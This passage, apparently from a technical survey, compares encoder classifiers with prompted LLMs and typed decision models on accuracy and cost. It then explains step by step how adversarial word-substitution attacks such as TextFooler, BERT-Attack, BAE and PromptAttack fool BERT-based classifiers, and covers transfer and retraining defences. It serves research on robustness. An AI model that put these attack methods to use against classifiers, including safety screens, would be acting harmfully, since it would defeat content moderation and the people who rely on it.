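Choosing the best of four encoders by test score slightly inflates their results, but even the weakest encoder beat every LLM method on all three hate-speech sets. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to regular patterns in how people disguise hateful words, which were rare in the LLMs' pretraining data. The encoders also had the simpler advantage of training on thousands of posts with the same kinds of disguise as the test posts, while the prompted models were given none.

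The order reverses in the last row. The statements there are simple claims such as "Beijing is a city in Palau", and their wording doesn't show whether they are true. An encoder cannot learn the world's geography from a few thousand labelled statements, but an LLM has already learned much of it in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues conclude that encoders suit tasks with recognisable textual patterns and LLMs suit tasks that need outside knowledge or deep understanding of meaning. The version published in November 2025 adds tests on more tasks, and they report that the conclusion still holds.

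The LLMs were small for their kind, with 7 or 8 billion weights, and were not fine-tuned, because of the cost. The experiment therefore mostly compares the value of labels with that of general knowledge.

### Encoders and causal models with identical training

Zhang and colleagues' encoders and LLMs differ in size, pretraining text and architecture all at once, so the results can't isolate the effect of two-way attention. Weller and colleagues built the Ettin models to isolate it, pairing encoders with causal models at sizes from 17 million to a billion weights. The two models in a pair have the same layers and train on the same text, up to two trillion tokens, and differ only in their attention pattern and prediction task.

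After fine-tuning on MNLI, the inference task, the encoder with 150 million weights scored 89.2%, and the causal model with 400 million weights scored 88.2%. The encoders also did better at searching web passages. Further masked training improved the causal models' search results but barely improved their MNLI scores, and they still scored lower overall. At 400 million weights, the causal model with this further training scored 41.4 on the search test, and the encoder scored 42.2.

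On tests of text completion and general knowledge, the causal models scored higher overall. A billion-weight encoder that Weller and colleagues had retrained to predict the next word trailed the causal model by more than six points on average. The encoders did better on some individual tests. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the 400-million-weight encoder scored 35.6 and its causal counterpart 33.6. On multiple-choice computer science questions, the retrained billion-weight encoder scored 37.0 and the causal model 27.0, but on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take several steps to solve, the encoder scored 18.9 and the causal model 32.0. So the encoder's advantage extends to multiple-choice knowledge questions, at least at this size.

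Weller and colleagues think that an encoder with 3 billion weights would probably beat the causal models of 7 billion or more that lead the search rankings, but nobody had trained one. Greater size may do little for classification, since going from 400 million to a billion weights raised the Ettin encoder's MNLI score only from 91.3% to 91.8%.

### Results when both sides have labels

Companies that can afford it may also fine-tune an LLM. *Advancing Single and Multi-task Text Classification through Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that a fully fine-tuned Llama 3 with 70 billion weights beat RoBERTa-large. This is not surprising, since the Llama model has about 200 times as many weights, but it shows that encoders have no lasting lead in accuracy.

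In September 2026 TypeSafe introduced Jev, a new kind of competitor, in a post by its founder (Almeida 2026, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*). Jev accepts a text and a list of questions with fixed answers and, like an encoder classifier, returns a probability for each answer. Like an LLM, it needs no training on the task, but it can't write text. Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft offer similar products, which researchers call typed decision models.

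In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the systems in 24 papers from leading language-processing conferences between 2024 and 2026 with Jev, keeping each paper's test data and scoring. Jev was given only the paper's label definitions. It matched or beat the paper's system on 12 of 46 test sets. These included all eight where the paper's system had not trained on the paper's labels, but only four of the other 38. Most of the other companies' products gave similar results.

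Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of the 34 cases where Jev fell short mainly to a rule that annotators followed but that the label's name doesn't mention. In one hate-speech dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that praise hate groups, even when the posts don't call for violence. The test set has 150 such posts, and Jev gave the label to 85. Writing the rules into the question raised scores by just 2.5 points on average, so the explanation is only partly confirmed.

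A model learns such rules from labelled examples, without anyone writing them down. Šuppa and Kopčan therefore gave every method the same 500 labelled examples, plus several hundred more for choosing settings, on 13 tasks where Jev had lost. The table shows how much of the gap between Jev's first score and the paper system's score each method closed in the median case. LoRA, in the last row, trains small added matrices and leaves the LLM's original weights unchanged.

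| Method | Gap closed | Cost of building it |
|---|---|---|
| Jev with corrected probabilities | 23% | $0.04 |
| Jev with questions improved by automatic search | 72% | $1.66 |
| Fine-tuned encoder, usually RoBERTa-large or DeBERTa-v3-large | 59% | 0.37 hours on a graphics processor |
| Qwen3.8 with 27 billion weights, fine-tuned with LoRA | 97% | 1.03 hours on a graphics processor |

The difference between 72% and 59% is smaller than it looks. On 12 of the 13 tasks taken together, the encoder and the improved questions were within two points of each other, and on the other task the encoder's training was unstable. The fine-tuned LLM's lead is firmer, as it was clearly ahead of the encoder on nine tasks and behind on none. With a few hundred labels, a fine-tuned LLM is the more accurate choice, and an encoder does about as well as a decision model given carefully written questions. Šuppa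 and Kopčan chose the papers by hand to include hard cases, and in eight of the 13 tasks unstated rules had caused large gaps. A random sample of classification jobs might show smaller gaps.

Other tests of Jev show encoders doing better. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) compares Jev with a classifier built on a small encoder, BGE-small, and trained on each task's labels. On CLINC-150, which sorts requests to a digital assistant into 150 types, the classifier reached 94.8% and Jev 91.3%. On a mixed set of decisions, Jev did better, with 73.2% to the classifier's 70.2%. *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026) cites a set of tests in which a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large beat the decision models on almost every labelled benchmark.

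Prompting other models can also give better results than prompting Jev. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early evidence, found that Jev trailed stronger hosted models by a median of 11.6 F1 points at labelling social-science texts. It also found that claims of equal accuracy often come from tests on which nearly every strong model scores close to 100%, so the tests can't show which model is more accurate.

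### What each side costs

Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT on four English datasets and ran them on rented servers with two virtual processors and no graphics card. The comparison models were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted through their makers' paid services at January 2026 prices. In the table, F1 is averaged over the labels, and costs are per million texts. The AG News costs and the Claude cost for DBPedia are calculated from the study's timings, token counts and prices.

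| Dataset | Best encoder | F1 | Cost | Best prompted LLM | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | RoBERTa | 94.8 | $33 | Claude, few-shot | 96.5 | $2,120 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | BERT | 94.4 | $8 | Claude, few-shot | 94.4 | $600 |
| AG News (topic, 4 labels) | RoBERTa | 94.6 | $10 | Claude, zero-shot | 91.4 | about $440 |
| DBPedia (type of entity, 14 labels) | BERT | 99.4 | $7–11 | Claude, zero-shot | 98.8 | about $750 |

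The LLM costs roughly 40 to 100 times as much as the encoder and is more accurate only on IMDB. GPT-4o without examples achieves most of that accuracy gain for $843, still 26 times RoBERTa's cost. Roitman estimates that LLMs cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision as specialised models, so these ratios are at the low end. The encoder costs assume a server that is always busy and exclude training and labelling. All four datasets have at least 25,000 training texts, and collecting that many for a new task could cost far more than the LLM's total cost.

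The measurements don't support Valdes Gonzalez's further claim that encoders are one to two orders of magnitude faster than LLMs. On SST-2, encoders were 2 to 14 times as fast. On the long IMDB reviews, GPT-4o was faster, with a median response time of 0.34 seconds, compared with 0.48 for BERT and 0.62 for RoBERTa. GPT-4o's delay must come from the network connection and the size of the model, because its answers here were a single token long and almost all of the delay came before that token. Valdes Gonzalez instead attributes the LLMs' delay partly to writing an answer token by token.

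A much bigger job was filtering FineWeb, a collection of web text for pretraining LLMs. To extract its educational part, FineWeb-Edu, its makers had to score 15 trillion tokens. They had the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 score some of the text, fine-tuned a BERT-like encoder on those scores, and ran the encoder over everything. According to Warner and colleagues, that last step took 6,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, which at $10 an hour comes to $60,000, or 0.4 cents per million tokens. Google's Gemini Flash, the cheapest option they considered in 2024, would have cost 7.5 cents per million tokens, or about $1.1 million in total, 19 times as much.

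This calculation comes from people who were launching a new encoder, and the FineWeb team did not publish it in this form. It implies that each processor handled almost 700,000 tokens a second, nearly four times BERT-base's speed on a consumer graphics card. An H100 is faster, but the encoder probably also processed only the start of long pages, because BERT-like models have a 512-token limit. An LLM processing the same shortened pages would have cost less than $1.1 million, so the true ratio may well be below 19.

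LLM-style classification has become cheaper since. Jevals' *What Is Jev?* (2026) lists Jev at 4.2 cents per million input tokens, with no charge for output. At that price, scoring FineWeb would cost $630,000, about ten times the encoder's bill. For small jobs on ordinary servers, the encoder may no longer have a price advantage. GPT-4o prompts containing an IMDB review averaged about 333 tokens, and a million prompts of that length would cost about $14 with Jev, compared with $12 to $33 for the three encoders. Label definitions make real requests longer, and Šuppa and Kopčan paid a median of $50 per million items. By late 2026, encoders are cheaper mainly for very large volumes on graphics processors.

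### Where people used encoders in 2025 and 2026

Most public descriptions of encoders in use are general, and companies seldom publish which model sits behind a particular filter.

Warner and colleagues list spam and abuse detection among the oldest uses, and content moderation systems have to check every post. Trained classifiers are also still more accurate here. On a test of spotting unsafe life advice, Jev scored 78.4 in Šuppa and Kopčan's comparison, and the trained classifier from the original paper scored 96.5. On HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset with three labels, the scores were 55.6 and 64.0.

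FineWeb-Edu is the best-documented case of scoring training data. Park and colleagues also list reward modelling, in which a small model grades an LLM's answers during the LLM's training.

**Routing requests.** A company may need to send a support ticket to the right department, or a question to the right model or software tool. Each request must quickly get one label from a known list. A research example is *WildSEEK* (2026), which studied how people seek information from chatbots. It fine-tuned ModernBERT-large because zero-shot methods did not classify the queries well enough. The model labelled 1,000 queries in about 11 seconds, and the researchers ran it on every turn of the conversations they had collected.

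A small classifier can check a user's message before an LLM answers it, and check the reply before the user sees it. Checking both doubles the number of texts to classify, so a low cost per text matters. Šuppa and Kopčan cite a 2026 comparison in which trained classifiers remained competitive with decision models at this job. Like any classifier, the screen can misclassify text that someone has worded to get past it.

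### The case against encoders

An encoder needs labelled examples to learn a new classification task, and many tasks and languages have none. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) compared prompted LLMs with available fine-tuned encoders on parliamentary speeches, news and web pages. Without any examples, the LLMs often matched or beat the encoders, and they did about as well in South Slavic languages as in English, but their outputs were less predictable.

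FineWeb-Edu got around the shortage by using labels written by an LLM. This works only if the LLM is already good at the task, because the encoder will also learn the LLM's mistakes. For a label with an unstated rule behind it, like "Incitement to Violence" above, the encoder would learn the literal meaning of the name rather than the rule.

The label set is also fixed, so adding a category means finding examples and training again, whereas a prompt needs only one more line. Fine-tuning the encoder once on natural language inference partly solves this. The developer enters the text as the premise and a sentence such as "this is about sport" as the hypothesis, then uses the probability of entailment as the label's score. The developer can try any label this way without retraining. *BTZSC* (2026) tested this on 22 datasets of topics, sentiment, intents and emotions. ModernBERT-large, fine-tuned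 on inference, averaged 60% accuracy, against 36% for the plain pretrained model. A smaller ModernBERT tuned to produce text vectors for search reached 65%. Accuracy varied widely, from over 90% on some sentiment datasets to under 30% on some with many labels.

Several of the new decision models are encoders that accept any list of options. According to *Joint or Per-Option?*, one of them, Laya, has 421 million weights and starts from ModernBERT, and others start from the Ettin encoders. The two approaches are therefore less separate than in 2024.

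Very long label lists are a problem for prompting too. Jev fell well short of the trained system on all five of Šuppa and Kopčan's test sets with more than 300 possible labels. On one of these, where the task is to choose the relation between two named things from a list of 352, Jev scored 54.1 and the trained system 89.1. The labelled examples for that task show what each category covers, which the category's name alone does not.

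A hosted model can also change without its users doing anything. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent Jev the same 6,324 requests twice, 173 labels differed, nearly all where its confidence was low. An encoder's weights stay the same until its owner retrains it, and the texts never leave the owner's machines. For medical or legal records, keeping the texts there may be reason enough to choose an encoder before anyone measures accuracy.

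The objection about knowledge and reasoning is the hardest to answer. More labels would not have closed the gap on true and false statements in Zhang and colleagues' test, because each new statement depends on a different fact. More pretraining doesn't seem to help much either, since Park and colleagues found a ceiling for encoders.

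## Using a masked language model to write adversarial examples

A classifier with high accuracy on ordinary test texts can still be easy to fool. Replacing a few words with near-synonyms often changes its answer, and a masked language model is a good source of replacements because it is pretrained to predict which words fit a gap. In 2020, two research teams published attacks based on this idea, BERT-Attack and BAE, and tested them on public datasets of reviews, news stories and sentence pairs.

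### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is a text that someone has altered so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a human reader would still give it the original label. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, set two conditions for an altered version X_adv of a text X, where F is the classifier:

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε

Sim measures how close two texts are in meaning, and ε is the lowest similarity the researchers accept. To compute Sim, they turn both texts into vectors with a separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, and compare the vectors' directions using cosine similarity.

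The formula does not include human judgement. If the changes really turn a good review into a bad one, the classifier is right to change its answer, and the text is not adversarial. Jin and colleagues therefore also require that people still give the text the same label, that its meaning stay the same and that it read naturally. A program can only estimate whether a text meets these requirements.

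Research on adversarial examples began with images, where an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see, using the gradient of the classifier's loss to choose the direction. This doesn't work for text, because a word can't be shifted by a tiny amount and a reader can see every replacement. Attacks on text therefore search for whole words to substitute. Some early attacks misspelt words instead, but a spell checker can often undo that.

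TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE assume black-box access, meaning the attacker can submit texts and see the classifier's label and scores, but not its weights or training data. Researchers report accuracy under attack, the share of test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. They also count how many words the attack changed and how many times it queried the classifier.

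### TextFooler and its fixed lists of synonyms

TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues introduced, works on one text at a time.

1. It deletes each word in turn and has the classifier score the shortened text. The word's importance is the drop in the score of the correct label: I_w = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w). If the deletion already changes the label, the program adds the rise in the new label's score.
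2. It sorts the words by importance and leaves out function words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the most important word, it collects up to 50 words with similar vectors (a cosine similarity above 0.7). The vectors come from earlier work that adjusted them specifically for finding synonyms.
4. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech or that push Sim below the threshold.
5. It tries each remaining candidate in the text. If any of them changes the label, it keeps the one that gives the most similar text and stops. Otherwise it keeps the one that lowers the correct label's score most, and moves on to the next word.

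Suppose a classifier gives "the story is dull" a 90% probability of being negative. If the probability falls to 55% without "dull" and 85% without "story", the words' importance scores are the drops of 0.35 and 0.05, so the program replaces "dull" first. If "slow" lowers the probability to 60% and "dreary" lowers it to 45%, the program picks "dreary", because with two labels a probability below 50% changes the classifier's answer.

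Jin and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned BERT on 1,000 test texts from each dataset. Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB's long film reviews, and from 86.0% to 11.5% on MR, which consists of single sentences from film reviews. Most of the drop depended on the ranking step. When they changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3% on MR. On AG News, it fell to 80.8% with random words and to 12.5% with ranked ones.

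TextFooler's main weakness is that it uses the same list of synonyms for a word in every sentence, so the list mixes all the word's senses. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, TextFooler turns "One man shows the ransom money to the other" into "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify" is close to one sense of "show", but not the one used here. The similarity check doesn't always catch such errors.

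Many of TextFooler's successes depend on such ill-fitting words. In *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) added GPT-2, a small causal language model, to discard candidates that did not suit the surrounding text. The attack's success rate fell from 77.0% to 34.0% on Yelp's restaurant reviews and from 56.1% to 23.1% on AG News.

### BERT-Attack keeps the original word in view

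A masked language model uses the context to propose words, so fewer of them need to be filtered out. In *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), Li, Ma and colleagues used the original pretrained BERT to attack classifiers fine-tuned from it. The attack keeps TextFooler's two stages, ranking and replacement, but changes how each works.

BERT-Attack ranks the words by replacing each one with [MASK], instead of deleting it, and measuring the fall in the correct label's logit. It then runs the pretrained BERT once on the whole unmasked text and saves the most probable tokens at every position. For each important word in turn, it filters the saved candidates and tries them in the text. As in TextFooler, it stops when the label changes. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

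Li, Ma and colleagues left the word unmasked for two reasons. First, it helps BERT suggest words with a similar meaning. If "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well. With "cat" in the input, BERT's vector at that position carries information about the word as well as its context, so its suggestions tend to be closer in meaning. This works because the 80/10/10 rule in pretraining also trained BERT to predict tokens at positions where an ordinary word was visible. Second, it takes less computation, since masking would require a new run of the model for every word replaced.

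BERT can suggest a word's opposite whether or not the original word is masked, because words like "good" and "bad" occur in the same contexts. For sentiment tasks, Li, Ma and colleagues therefore use a dictionary to remove antonyms, though they acknowledge that some antonyms and unrelated words still get through.

WordPiece splits rare words into pieces, so BERT suggests replacements for each piece separately and the program has to join them into words. With 50 suggestions per piece, a word of two pieces has 2,500 possible replacements. BERT scores the combinations, and the program keeps the most plausible ones. When Li, Ma and colleagues skipped these words instead, accuracy under attack on Yelp rose from 5.1% to 7.1%, so replacing rare words contributes only a little to the attack.

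One BERT-Attack example is a negative review of a BBC adaptation of *Northanger Abbey*. The reviewer asks why the film changes so many facts, and suggests it was "to make the story more 'horrible?'" BERT-Attack replaced "story" with "plot", the only change in the printed passage, and the classifier's answer went from negative to positive. Neither word expresses an opinion, and the change would not make any reader think better of the film. In another review, which ends "i highly recommend it", the attack replaced "highly" with "inordinately", and the answer went from positive to negative.

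The table compares the two attacks on BERT. SNLI is an inference dataset like MNLI, and for both the attacks changed only the hypothesis.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | TextFooler: accuracy | Words changed | Queries | BERT-Attack: accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1% | 1,134 | 11.4 | 4.4% | 454 |
| Yelp | 95.6 | 6.6 | 12.8% | 743 | 5.1 | 4.1% | 273 |
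| AG News | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0% | 357 | 10.6 | 15.4% | 213 |
| SNLI | 89.4 | 4.0 | 18.5% | 60 | 7.4 | 12.4% | 16 |
| MNLI | 85.1 | 9.6 | 15.2% | 78 | 7.9 | 8.8% | 19 |

Accuracy under attack is similar for BERT-Attack and TextFooler, except on SNLI, where TextFooler lowered it further. SNLI hypotheses average only eight words, which gives BERT little context. BERT-Attack changes fewer words and uses fewer queries than TextFooler. An average IMDB review has 215 words, and BERT-Attack changes 4.4% of them, or about nine, compared with 13 for TextFooler. Ranking takes one query per word, which accounts for nearly half of BERT-Attack's 454 queries on IMDB.

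Li, Ma and colleagues think that long reviews are easy to attack because the classifier relies on a few words. This explanation is consistent with classifiers learning shortcuts from training data during fine-tuning, though the researchers did not test it directly.

They also tested the ranking step on MNLI, where accuracy without an attack is 85.1%. Starting with the most important words cut accuracy to 7.9%, compared with 20.2% for random order and 27.2% for starting with the least important. BERT's suggestions therefore do a lot of damage even in an unhelpful order. The differences between orderings are much smaller than in Jin and colleagues' test, where random choice left accuracy above 59% on all three datasets they tried. However, Jin and colleagues kept the share of changed words fixed, while here it rose from 8.8% to 15.0% when the attack started with the least important words.

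### BAE hides the word and can insert new ones

*BAE* (BERT-based Adversarial Examples; Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) describes a similar attack, developed at about the same time. Like TextFooler, it ranks words by the effect of deleting them. But to find replacements, it masks the chosen word and takes the 50 tokens that BERT predicts as most probable from the context alone.

Masking hides the original word from BERT, so its suggestions fit the grammar but may not preserve the meaning. If "good" is masked in "the food was good", BERT may well suggest "bad". BAE therefore relies more on its filters. It discards tokens of a different part of speech, removes antonyms for sentiment tasks, and requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the whole altered text and the original. If several candidates change the label, it keeps the one closest in meaning to the original.

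BAE can also add words, because a mask doesn't need an original word in its position. The program puts a [MASK] to the left or right of an important word, and BERT fills it in. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's example, BERT correctly classified "This film offers many delights and surprises" as positive. The insertion attack changed the sentence to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", and BERT classified it as negative. "Lovely" and "pleasant" are both favourable words, so the error doesn't come from a loss of positive wording.

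The table gives BERT's accuracy under attack on three of their seven datasets. TREC sorts questions by the type of answer they ask for, and Subj separates opinions from factual statements.

| Attack | MR | TREC | Subj |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 | 97.6 | 97.0 |
| TextFooler | 30.7 | 42.8 | 69.5 |
| BAE, replacing words | 44.1 | 37.2 | 77.2 |
| BAE, inserting words | 32.1 | 32.2 | 74.6 |
| BAE, replacing or inserting | 20.3 | 23.6 | 64.0 |
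| BAE, replacing and then inserting | 19.2 | 20.2 | 58.5 |

Inserting words helps more than changing the model that suggests replacements. Garg and Ramakrishnan also tested BAE on reviews from Amazon, Yelp and IMDB, but each set has only 100 test sentences, averaging 10 to 18 words. Their IMDB results are therefore not comparable with those in the previous table, which come from full-length reviews.

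Results for the same attack also vary between papers. TextFooler left BERT with 11.5% accuracy on MR in Jin and colleagues' test and 30.7% in the BAE paper, probably partly because the filters differed. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, reran BAE on BERT and got 36.5% accuracy on MR, against 44.1% in the original paper. On AG News, BAE lowered accuracy only from 95.1% to 81.6%, while BERT-Attack had lowered it to 10.6%. The altered news stories had an average similarity to the originals of 0.93 for BAE and 0.63 for BERT-Attack. Much of the gap between the two attacks is probably due to how much their filters allow the meaning to change.

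Singh and colleagues' own attack uses word vectors instead of a masked language model. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts, combines the most damaging ones and adds random replacements. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on MR to 19.5%, compared with 36.5% for BAE, but it changed 20.7% of the words instead of 13.7% and needed about twice as many queries. A masked language model is therefore not necessary for a high success rate, and mainly provides replacements that fit the sentence.

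### Does it help to attack BERT with BERT?

Most classifiers of this kind start from a public checkpoint, so an attacker can often use the same weights to suggest replacements. The evidence leans slightly against this helping the attack.

Garg and Ramakrishnan attacked classifiers based on an LSTM, a convolutional network (an older design that scans short runs of words) and BERT. The table shows each classifier's accuracy under BAE's replacement attack minus its accuracy under TextFooler. A positive number means that BAE reduced accuracy less than TextFooler did.

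| Dataset | LSTM | Convolutional network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −10.0 | −26.0 | +6.0 |
| Yelp | −8.0 | −13.0 | +4.0 |
| IMDB | +2.0 | −8.0 | +14.0 |
| MR | −1.3 | −0.4 | +13.3 |
| MPQA (opinions) | −2.8 | −4.3 | +7.6 |
| Subj | −8.3 | −7.9 | +7.7 |
| TREC | −10.0 | −18.0 | −5.6 |

BAE was more effective than TextFooler in 13 of 14 comparisons on the older classifiers, but in only one of seven on BERT. Garg and Ramakrishnan attribute the weaker result on BERT to shared parameters, since the BERT that suggests the words and the BERT inside the classifier had the same weights before fine-tuning. A word that gets a high probability from the first model may therefore barely change the vectors inside the second.

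However, the two older classifiers in this experiment used the same kind of word vectors as TextFooler, which researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together. TextFooler picks replacements whose vectors are close to the original word's, so they probably changed these classifiers' input very little. That would weaken TextFooler against the older classifiers, just as shared weights weaken BAE against BERT. The table fits the idea that an attack is weaker when it shares its representation of words with the target, but it can't show how large the effect is for BERT alone.

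Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly with their own attack, CLARE, which masks words as BAE does and can also merge two words into one. They always attacked a BERT classifier fine-tuned on AG News and varied only the model that suggested the words. With suggestions from BERT-base, the attack succeeded on 78.4% of texts and changed 8.3% of the words. With suggestions from RoBERTa-base, it succeeded on 79.3% and changed 6.3%. They suggest that a model's own information is less efficient for attacking it. But RoBERTa is also the better-trained model, so it may make better suggestions for any target. They would have had to attack a RoBERTa classifier as well to separate the two explanations.

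BERT-Attack's results suggest that training a classifier from a different checkpoint than the attacker's gives it little protection. Li, Ma and colleagues used BERT-base to suggest replacement words in attacks on both BERT-base and BERT-large classifiers. On IMDB, the attack succeeded on 87% of the texts that each classifier had labelled correctly. On Yelp, it succeeded on 95% for BERT-base and 92% for BERT-large.

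### When the attacker sees less

TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE all need the classifier's scores. If a system returns only a label, deleting one word usually doesn't change the output, so the ranking step fails. Label-only attacks instead change words at random until the label is wrong, then restore original words as long as it stays wrong. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) improve on this in *LBA* by estimating each word's importance from how often changing it has coincided with a wrong label so far. They report better results than earlier label-only attacks for the same number of queries, on six models that include BERT, Llama 2 and GPT-4o.

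An attacker with no access to the target classifier could write examples against their own classifier and hope that these also fool the target. Researchers call this transfer, and it is weak for BERT-Attack. Li, Ma and colleagues ran texts altered to fool one classifier through another. On IMDB, the second classifier still labelled 71% to 87% of them correctly, depending on the pair of classifiers. On MNLI it labelled 43% to 60% correctly, so the attack transfers better there. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern with TextFooler, where the second classifier labelled 75% to 90% correctly on IMDB and 49% to 68% on SNLI.

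Jin and colleagues conclude that examples made against the most accurate classifier, BERT, are the best at fooling other classifiers. Their figures support this in only one of the four cases where it can be checked. On IMDB, for instance, texts made against the LSTM fooled the convolutional network more often than texts made against BERT did.

The most thorough study is Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, which covers 63 classifiers. It leaves out BERT-Attack and BAE because they can't guarantee that a replacement is a synonym, and takes synonyms from a dictionary instead. The table shows how often examples made against one type of classifier also fooled another type on AG News. The BERT group includes RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT.

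| Made against | Fooled an LSTM | Fooled a convolutional network | Fooled a BERT-type model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Convolutional network | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT-type model | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Fewer than half of the examples transferred even between classifiers of the same type, so many adversarial examples depend on the details of one trained model. This is unsurprising because fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint differ considerably.

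Yuan and colleagues also changed one property of the classifiers at a time and compared each transfer rate with the rate between two copies that differed only in their random starting weights. A different way of splitting text into tokens lowered the rate by 29 points, a different type of network by 20, different word vectors by 9 and a different number of layers by 7. The effect of tokenization may partly explain why the BERT-type models resist examples made against other classifiers, since they use pieces of words where many of the older classifiers use whole words. Pretraining may also contribute. Yuan and colleagues observed that BERT-type models spread their attention over more words of a text, which makes a few replacements less likely to change the answer.

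Some replacements, however, fooled all 63 classifiers, such as changing "cut" to "contract" in a story about NASA's budget. Errors that so many different networks share probably come from patterns in the training data. Yuan and colleagues propose using such replacements to find biases in a dataset.

### Retraining on the altered texts

An obvious defence is to generate adversarial examples from the training set, keep the labels of the original texts, and train a classifier on them. All three teams that tried this found the new classifier modestly more robust when they attacked it with the same method.

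| Attack and dataset | Accuracy under attack, before | After retraining | Words changed, before | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, MR | 11.5 | 18.7 | 16.7% | 21.0% |
| TextFooler, SNLI | 4.0 | 8.3 | 18.5% | 20.1% |
| BERT-Attack, MNLI | 7.9 | 23.1 | 8.8% | 10.5% |

Retraining lowered accuracy on unaltered MNLI texts only slightly, from 85.1% to 84.6%, but the retrained classifier still got about three-quarters of the texts wrong under attack. On AG News, retraining lowered CLARE's success rate from 79.1% to 61.1% and raised the share of words it had to change from 6.1% to 11.2%. Retraining makes the attack harder but doesn't stop it, because the program can search again for words that fool the new classifier.

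### Large language models as the source of replacements

An LLM can replace BERT in the attack. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, kept the ranking step and had ChatGLM-Pro, a Chinese LLM, generate 15 synonyms for each important word. Because the LLM was given the whole sentence and asked to preserve its meaning, it could choose synonyms that fit the word's sense in that sentence, which neither a fixed list nor BERT can do reliably.

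They also applied stricter filters than earlier work did. The attack could not change names or pronouns, the altered text had to keep a similarity of 0.9 to the original, and each new word's vector had to be close to the vector of the word it replaced. They ran TextFooler and BAE with each attack's original filters and again with the stricter ones. The table gives BERT's accuracy on 500 texts from each dataset.

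| Attack | MR | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 92.4 | 97.0 |
| TextFooler, original filters | 9.0 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| BAE, original filters | 35.8 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| TextFooler, strict filters | 60.2 | 22.2 | 32.8 |
| BAE, strict filters | 73.6 | 58.8 | 76.2 |
| LLM synonyms, strict filters | 65.4 | 42.8 | 56.0 |

Under the same rules, the LLM's synonyms did more damage than BERT's on all three datasets, and human judges rated the results more natural. TextFooler still did the most damage, but the word-vector filter favours it because it already picks its candidates by the distance between such vectors. The filters themselves had a larger effect. They reduced BAE's success rate on Yelp from 59% to 21%, so most of its earlier successes there depended on replacements that the strict filters reject.

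*An LLM can Fool Itself* (2023) introduced PromptAttack, which drops the separate ranking and replacement steps and needs neither a masked language model nor scores from the classifier. It gives an LLM a text with its correct label and asks for a small change that keeps the meaning but causes the same LLM to misclassify the text. A filter then checks that the meaning has survived. PromptAttack worked less well as models improved. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), Sultana, Rashid and colleagues found that it misled GPT-4o and the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 in at most 1.2% of cases, while rewrites that LLMs tailored to each text misled them far more often.

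## Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

A word that fits a gap may not mean the same as the original. "Bad" often fits where "good" does, so replacing words with a masked language model's suggestions can change a text's correct label. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *HQA-VLAttack* that a model may suggest either "love" or "hate" for the gap in "I [MASK] you". Their attack, on models that link images to text, takes replacements from the same adjusted word vectors as TextFooler and uses BERT only for words that have no such vector.

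Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, counted how many of the replacement words that attack methods propose are synonyms of the original words. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News stories and had three methods propose 30 replacements for each. They sorted the proposals with WordNet, a database that lists synonyms for each sense of a word.

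| Method (attack that uses it) | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, another sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted word vectors (TextFooler) | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden (BAE) | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible (BERT-Attack) | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Chiang and Lee's text assigns the two BERT methods to the opposite attacks. BERT-Attack leaves the word visible to get more true synonyms. This nearly doubles their number, but they still make up fewer than one in 200 proposals. WordNet's lists are strict, so the last column probably includes some words that a reader would accept. The attacks also filter the proposals before using them, so these counts can't show how many finished texts keep their meaning, and researchers have to ask people instead.

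### The attack designers' own checks

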